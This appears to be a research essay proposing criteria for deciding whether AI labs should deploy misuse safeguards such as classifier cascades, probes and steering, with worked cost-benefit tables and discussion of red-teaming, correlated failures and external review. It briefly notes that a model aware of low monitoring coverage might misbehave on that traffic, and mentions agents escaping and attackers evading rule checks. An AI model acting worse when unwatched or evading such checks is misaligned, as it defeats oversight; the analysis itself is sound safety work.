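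The danger is greater for some monitoring figures, because AI models can read them too. If a model learned from its training data that its lab checked only a small share of a certain kind of traffic, it might behave worse on that traffic. A lab could reasonably give that figure to reviewers first and publish it after closing the monitoring gap.

Most figures on a safeguard's side effects would hardly help anyone get past it. For example, an attacker could do little with the knowledge that a classifier adds 1% to computation, delays answers by a tenth of a second or wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000. Competitors might learn something about the lab's efficiency, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already published such figures, along with the safeguards' designs. Public safety is therefore a much better reason to hide a safeguard's particular weaknesses than to hide these figures.

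A lab can let independent reviewers check facts that would help attackers if published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the nonpublic evidence that Anthropic gave the evaluation nonprofit, including an internal review of the February Risk Report and some results of internal monitoring. METR's review concerned automated AI research, but a lab could let reviewers examine its classifiers in the same way. They could confirm a detection rate or an estimate of averted harm without publishing the attacks behind it.

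Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A report on a model that could help make biological weapons but could not automate AI research would not trigger the requirement, no matter how much the company redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review anyway, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report.

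When a review does take place, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be approved by the Trust. They publish their own assessment, including whether the redactions affect their disagreements with the company. At least 200 employees also receive the full report and can object if the public version is misleading. Employees have expertise and access, but they have careers and often shares at stake, so they can't replace outsiders.

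Anthropic has since gone further by placing evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company. Johnson reports they have "employee-like access" to its models. Such evaluators would be most useful for a decision about a classifier if they could also see the options the company rejected and the estimates it made beforehand. Without those, they could check whether a safeguard works but not whether a cheaper or better one was available.

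## Proposed decision criteria, worked through on one model

Anthropic's risk-benefit determination covers the whole company, so it can't settle whether one particular filter is worth running. The standard tools of risk management don't settle it either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviews several of them, including cost-benefit analysis, and finds their suitability for frontier AI largely untested. The procedure proposed here borrows from more than one:

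1. Name the route by which the harm would happen, and give a range for its baseline risk.
2. List the options and discard the dominated ones.
3. If tests can't rule out that the model could help cause a catastrophe, require a minimum safeguard.
4. Beyond that minimum, deploy a safeguard unless its added cost is grossly disproportionate to its added benefit.
5. Count only what the safeguard adds to those already running.
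6. Run it silently first, then let it flag exchanges, then let it block them.
7. Decide in advance what would trigger a review or removal.
8. Publish the reasoning.

A lab should discard bad options early, since it can often do so without knowing how many people an epidemic would kill. It doesn't need a value per life until the fourth step.

### One route to harm at a time

A lab has a better chance of estimating the benefit of preventing misuse if it considers a specific scenario, because nobody can estimate the benefit for misuse in general. For example, a science graduate might want to make a contagious virus and need the model's help for several months. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the risk from such a scenario.

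In this method, the developer pays a red team to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long each person takes. When the developer would have banned a participant, it tells them so but leaves the account open, then adds the delay a ban would have caused, which it measures in a separate test. The developer then uses a model to compare the total with the time that real novices would be willing to spend. If a safeguard turns a three-month project into a two-year one, most novices would presumably give up.

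This measures protection by how much effort attackers need, which is more informative about a whole project than a detection rate for single exchanges. The weak point is the estimate of how long attackers would persist, because it comes from expert surveys.

The lab should also measure added risk against a fixed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use different baselines, including competitors' models and their own previous model. If each model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can rise substantially without anyone having approved the overall increase.

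### Dominated options

Compared with the cascade with a probe, Anthropic's older pair of classifiers used more computation, refused more requests and had a higher rate of discovered vulnerabilities. A lab can therefore reject the older pair without deciding how much each of these measures matters relative to the others.

The list of options should include measures other than filters, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or releasing the model later. Safety engineers generally prefer protection built into a product to guards added afterwards, because guards can fail or people can get round them. A lab that compares filters only with each other would not notice if a different kind of measure were better than all of them.

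### The minimum safeguard

Three labs have already added safeguards before they had proof of danger. Anthropic did so with Opus 4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI activated its safeguards for highly capable models on GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Google DeepMind added mitigations when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

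A sensible minimum would be the cheapest option that covers every route to the model and yields no universal jailbreak after a fixed amount of paid attack. The attackers should include automated systems, because Anthropic's automated system easily outperformed its bounty hunters in October 2026. If no option passes, the lab can block whole subjects, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or hold the model back.

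### How much more than the minimum

For anything beyond the minimum, the proposal uses the British test of gross disproportion, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also recommends for frontier AI. The paper notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of a risk infinite, and presents the test as a solution. The test can't solve this problem alone, because an infinite benefit would justify any cost. A lab has to apply it to finite events, such as an epidemic that kills a million people.

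A multiple of three seems reasonable. At $10 million per life, the lab would have to spend up to $30 million to avert one expected death. Applying British inspectors' highest multiple to the lower British value per life gives about the same figure. The test should lean towards safety because the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it and the lab knows far more about its model than they do.

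Before applying the multiple, the lab should subtract any deaths a safeguard causes, for instance by delaying medical research, from the deaths it prevents. Otherwise a filter that caused two deaths for each one it prevented could still pass. The lab should also rank the measures that pass by cost per death averted, so that it doesn't pay $30 million for something that better security would achieve for $5 million.

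### What a second safeguard adds

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they failed on the same attacks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if the layers always fail together. They conclude that a safeguard with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a stronger one with the usual weaknesses.

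For two checks on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the share of attacks each check misses, and ρ for the correlation between their misses:

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a production database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules missed more on its own (13.4%), but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts. Adding the rules to that judge therefore caught more than adding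 the second judge.

A safeguard can also improve on its own without improving the system it is part of. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules, which cut the rules' misses by a fifth on a stricter count. But when the rules were combined with three AI judges, the new pack caught no additional dangerous actions, because the judges had already caught the ones it detected.

Nobody tested these checks against attacks adapted to them, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules missed 53% of one set of actions they had not been designed for. Fixed rules are therefore worth adding to catch an agent's mistakes, but they are probably a poor defense against a skilled attacker.

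Overlap is a particular concern for labs because they often build their classifiers from their own models. For example, Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a cascade whose second check is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models with a shared origin share blind spots, and cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

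However, you can't predict overlap from the design alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on attack attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though the probe depends on the guarded model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combinations of safeguards by attacking them directly. None of the four pairs they built blocked more attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone. All seven of their safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, although the separate refusals added up to only 60%. The combination refused 23 prompts out of 100 that no single safeguard had refused. These were small, older models, and the harmless prompts deliberately resembled harmful ones, so a frontier lab shouldn't expect the same rates, but it should expect that safeguards may interact.

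The number of attacks a safeguard blocks can be misleading. On one model, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because the ones it blocked would have failed anyway. A lab should attack the complete system with and without the new safeguard, count the successful attacks, and send the same harmless requests through both versions.

### The costs for one lab

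Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on inference and handles 300 billion exchanges. It values each expected death averted at $10 million and each wrongly blocked exchange at $0.25, or 30 seconds of a user's time at $30 an hour. Engineering for a classifier costs $20 million a year. These inputs are illustrative, but the refusal rates and the classifiers' relative computing costs come from Anthropic's measurements.

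| Option | Computation | Wrong refusals | Lost capability | Engineering | Total | Break-even deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with probe | $100 million | $37.5 million | none assumed | $20 million | $158 million | 16 |
| Cascade without probe | $659 million | $27 million | none assumed | $20 million | $706 million | 71 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | $3.56 billion | $28.5 million | none assumed | $20 million | $3.6 billion | 360 |
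| Steering every exchange | negligible | none assumed | $500 million | not counted | $500 million | 50 |
| Steering 2% of exchanges | negligible | none assumed | $10 million | not counted | $10 million | 1 |

The exchange classifier's computing cost is based on an assumed overhead of 35.6%, 1.5 times the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system. The steering rows are based on the assumptions that users get $50 billion of value a year from the product and that steering reduces the value of each answer it affects by 1%. If steering also required $20 million of engineering, the cost of the cheaper version would triple, while the cost of the more expensive one would hardly change.

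The exchange classifier isn't strictly dominated, because it refused 0.038% of traffic while the cascade with a probe refused 0.050%. Using the classifier would spare the lab's users 36 million wrong refusals a year, but the lab would pay about $3.45 billion more for computation, or $96 for each refusal avoided. Refusals and computation are both costs in dollars, so the lab can add them before comparing the options, and the classifier's small advantage disappears when it does.

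The classifier could still be worth the money if it stopped many more attacks than the cascade. Red-teamers found two serious vulnerabilities in the classifier and one in the cascade, after a similar number of attempts. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the cascade about 55% of the time, so the red-teaming gives almost no evidence that either is better. In a separate test on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade with a probe stopped more attacks than running its classifier on everything, using about a hundredth of the computation. They tuned the combination on the same attacks, which somewhat inflates its result.

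The $3.6 billion figure also overstates the exchange classifier's cost, since newer models and software have cut its computing cost by a factor of three. A modern version would cost this lab about $1.2 billion a year. To break even, it would still have to avert about 108 more deaths a year than the cascade, or 36 at a multiple of three, and no published test suggests that it would avert any more than the cascade does.

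### The benefits for the same lab

The harm averted is much less certain than the costs, so the lab should calculate at least two cases. The first row of this table uses Righetti's estimates for attacks by individuals and small groups when AI can coach them. The cautious case uses the bottom of the 90% range, and the middle case uses the median. The other inputs are illustrative.

| | Cautious case | Middle case |
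|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, expected deaths a year | 1,200 | 14,000 |
| Share that would come through this model | 10% | 30% |
| Share of that risk the cascade stops | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the blocked harm that doesn't happen anyway | 10% | 50% |
| Expected deaths averted a year | 6 | 1,680 |

In the middle case, the cascade's benefit is more than 100 times its cost. In the cautious case, it costs $158 million, about 2.6 times its $60 million benefit. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test in that case, but the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

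These cases also show why a minimum safeguard makes sense. If the lab deploys the cascade and the cautious case is true, it wastes about $98 million a year, but if it leaves the cascade out and the middle case is true, it loses about $16.6 billion a year. If these are the only two possibilities, the lab should deploy the cascade when it thinks the middle case has more than about a 0.6% chance of being true.

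### Whether to add steering

In the middle case, 420 of the 2,100 preventable deaths a year remain once the cascade is running. Suppose steering alone would stop 40% of the attacks. The number of remaining deaths steering would avert depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the cascade.

| Correlation between misses | Extra deaths averted | Steering every exchange, $500 million | Steering 2% of exchanges, $10 million |
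|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | Breaks even | Breaks even |
| 0.3 | 45 | Passes only with the multiple of three | Breaks even |
| 0.4 | 3 | Fails | Breaks even |

Steering with the same measured strength could therefore be well worth the money or waste $500 million. Nobody has published the correlation between steering and a production classifier, so the lab can't justify steering every exchange until it measures that correlation.

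Steering 2% of exchanges looks much better, but the figures in the last column are based on the assumption that it stops as many attacks as steering everything. That requires a trigger that fires on nearly every attack and on few other exchanges. If the trigger were a probe similar to the one in the cascade, both would tend to miss the same attacks, and steering could add almost no benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes steering and similar controls as still brittle and unable to give meaningful safety assurances. Conditional steering is therefore worth testing, because it would have few drawbacks if it worked, but it isn't yet worth relying on.

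The 1% loss may also be too low. The gentlest honesty steering that Herbster and colleagues tried reduced correct exam answers by about 4%. At that rate, steering every exchange would cost $2 billion and would not break even in any row of the table.

### Which inputs change the decision

If the minimum didn't apply, the cascade would have to pass the test of gross disproportion. The next table shows how changing one input at a time would affect the result.

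| Change | Yearly cost | Break-even deaths averted | Deaths averted needed at a multiple of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $158 million | 16 | 5.3 |
| Compute overhead of 5% | $558 million | 56 | 19 |
| Refusal rate of 0.38% | $405 million | 41 | 14 |
| $1 per wrong refusal | $270 million | 27 | 9 |
| Engineering at $100 million | $238 million | 24 | 8 |
| $2.9 million per life | $158 million | 54 | 18 |
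| $14.1 million per life | $158 million | 11 | 3.7 |

In the middle case, none of these changes would alter the decision, because the cascade averts at least 30 times as many deaths as it needs to. In the cautious case, where the cascade averts six deaths, every change except the last would lead the lab to reject it. Better cost estimates are therefore useful only if the benefit is near the bottom of its range.

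Substitution is the input most likely to move the benefit there. In the middle case, the cascade at least breaks even unless more than 99.5% of the harm it blocks happens anyway. A free model with equal ability in biology and no filter could bring that share close to the threshold.

The table leaves out delay. If the second check added a tenth of a second to each exchange that reaches it (5.5% of the total), users would lose time worth about $14 million a year at $30 an hour, which would raise the break-even point from 16 deaths to 17. If the cascade added the same delay to every exchange, the loss would be $250 million, more than all the cascade's other costs combined.

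### Silent trials, flags and blocks

In a silent trial, like Anthropic's month-long one for its cascade, the safeguard scores live traffic but doesn't act on the results, so every answer stays the same. This is unlike the hidden changes to Fable 5's answers that Anthropic planned and then dropped, according to *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026).

The lab can measure the overall refusal rate quickly. To estimate a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, it needs about 400 flagged exchanges, which it would collect in under two minutes if flags were independent. Finding out which flags were wrong and whom they affected takes much longer. Reading 400 exchanges at five minutes each takes 33 hours, and the trial should run for at least a few weeks to include unusual users and long projects.

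A silent trial can't show how attackers will react, since they don't know about it. The flagging stage tests whether staff can act on what the safeguard finds. Only blocking shows whether attackers learn to evade the safeguard and whether customers leave. The lab can begin by blocking for a small random share of users and comparing their cancellation rate with everyone else's, as long as the older safeguards still apply to both groups.

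If no other safeguard is in place during the silent trial, each month without the cascade adds 140 expected deaths in the middle case. The lab should therefore finish the trial before it releases the model widely, or run the trial behind an existing filter. Sonnet 4.5 already had Anthropic's ASL-3 protections during the cascade's silent month.

The value of testing depends on whether the result could change the decision. Suppose the lab thinks it equally likely that steering every exchange would avert 168 extra deaths a year or only 3. If it deploys steering without finding out which, the expected net benefit is about $357 million a year. If it finds out first and deploys steering only if the figure is 168, the expected net benefit is $590 million. The information is therefore worth about $233 million a year, far more than the few million dollars a red-teaming exercise costs. Even if the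 lab ran no steering while it waited, the exercise would pay for itself within a year as long as it took less than about 4.7 months. Real tests are never perfectly informative, so the $233 million and the 4.7 months are upper limits.

A better estimate of the deaths the cascade would avert has almost no value before deployment, because the lab would deploy the cascade in both cases. The lab should use the silent trial mainly to find wrong refusals and software faults, which engineers can fix.

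### Triggers for review and removal

Labs already tighten and loosen safeguards after launch. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported the model's new classifier in July, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported its looser biology filter in August. Both changes may have been right, but unless a lab says beforehand what would lead it to change a safeguard, outsiders can't tell whether it is responding to evidence or to complaints.

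Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer monitor social media and black markets for jailbreaks after launch and keep paying people to attack the safeguards. The developer would then estimate the risk a month ahead, and fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes a preset limit. One month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a fix takes, so a lab that needs three months to retrain a classifier has to forecast three months ahead.

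For the illustrative lab, the triggers might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak stays unfixed for seven days | Block the subjects it reaches until a fix passes testing |
| Some route to the model turns out to bypass the classifier | Close the route and search its past traffic |
| Wrong refusals exceed 0.1% of all exchanges, or 2% for any profession | Narrow the filter or exempt more vetted users |
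| The lab changes the model or adds another safeguard | Measure the added benefit again |
| An equally capable open-weight model appears | Estimate substitution again |
| Six months pass without a review | Review the safeguard anyway |

Removing a safeguard should require as much evidence as deploying one. A safeguard that rarely triggers may be redundant, or it may be deterring attackers. The lab can partly distinguish these cases by checking whether its other safeguards also caught everything this one stopped. If they did for a year, including during red-teaming, the lab can let the safeguard score traffic without blocking it and monitor the results. Without a removal rule, safeguards would tend to accumulate, because an employee who removes one takes the blame for any later attack and gets little credit for reducing refusals.

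### What to publish

The lab should publish the route to harm, the range for each input, the options it rejected, the refusal rates for the groups most affected, and the triggers. It can withhold the safeguard's specific weaknesses. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge each redaction in its Risk Reports and to try to explain it briefly. The same rule would suit decisions about individual safeguards.

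Publishing the rejected options matters most. If readers know that a lab chose a $158 million cascade over a $1.2 billion classifier, they can ask whether the extra money would have bought any more protection.

### Is the precision false?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty and struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that ends in a single number. A lab shouldn't announce that the cascade averts 1,680 deaths a year, for example, because the true number could easily be 30 times lower or higher.

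The procedure only requires knowing whether the benefit is above or below a threshold, and whether the answer stays the same across the plausible range, so it doesn't need that number. This is close to robust decision making, a method in which climate and disaster planners test each option against many possible futures. Jones took a similar approach to national spending on AI safety by drawing values for the main assumptions at random. The illustrative cascade passes in both cases, while steering every exchange passes or fails depending on a correlation that nobody has measured. Reporting that dependence is more useful than averaging the possibilities into one confident estimate.

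The objection is much stronger for unauthorised actions by AI agents. No published estimate of their baseline risk is comparable to those for biological attacks, and a range from zero to extinction can't guide a decision. Here the lab should rely on the minimum safeguard and on comparisons between measures against the same threat. It can still find that checking every tool call would stop more escapes per dollar than reading a sample of transcripts, without knowing how harmful an escape would be.

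### Would competitors gain?

A lab may argue that its safeguards only send customers and attackers to less careful rivals. The part about customers depends on how much the safeguards cost. The cascade costs the lab itself $120 million a year, which is 0.04 cents per exchange, or 1.2% of its inference spending. It's hard to believe that this would decide a race between labs, though an overhead of 35.6% might. Dung and Mai treat a high "safety tax" as one way safety techniques fail, because the more a technique costs, the more developers will skip it. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper can therefore prevent more harm than research that makes it slightly stronger.

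The other half of the argument concerns substitution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that allows the case for releasing a model to consider the capabilities and mitigations of other public models. It is reasonable to consider another model if its weights are open, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. That reason doesn't apply to a rival's hosted model, because the rival could add a filter at any time.

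The lab should therefore calculate the benefit twice, once with its rivals' current safeguards and once assuming they match its own. If 99.9% of the harm blocked in the middle case would happen anyway through unguarded hosted models, the cascade would avert only about three deaths a year and fail the test. If the rivals added filters and that share fell to 50%, it would avert 1,680 a year. So a rival's unguarded hosted model should not excuse a lab from the minimum safeguard, though it may be a good reason not to buy expensive extras.

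A lab with a clear lead can't use this argument. Anthropic's policy reflects this for models that can automate AI research. The company promises that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

### Can a lab be trusted with the estimates?

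The people who estimate the inputs often own shares in the company that pays for the safeguards. They can get the answer they want without lying, by repeatedly choosing the lower end of a reasonable range.

In the middle case, the result for the cascade would be difficult to manipulate, because the lab would have to understate each of the four factors in the benefit more than threefold to push the cascade below the break-even point. The result for steering every exchange is much easier to manipulate, because a small change in the assumed correlation reverses it. External reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the close decisions.

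Bias can also favor an intervention. A safety team may overstate the benefit of its own classifier, and a lab may present a filter that protects its business, such as one meant to stop others from copying the model's abilities, as a safeguard for the public. When deciding whether such a filter passes, the lab should count the harm it prevents but not the revenue it protects.

The best protection against biased estimates is to have people write them down before they see the results. A lab can check forecasts of the refusal rate, the compute overhead and the hours it takes to find a jailbreak, though not forecasts of deaths averted. If a team's forecasts are usually too favourable to the option it prefers, reviewers can adjust for that next time.

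Anthropic says its external reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies. It also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own policy, but that review covers procedure, not results. A lab could pass such a review by following all eight steps with badly chosen numbers. Reviewers need the authority to replace the lab's inputs with their own and publish the resulting decision.
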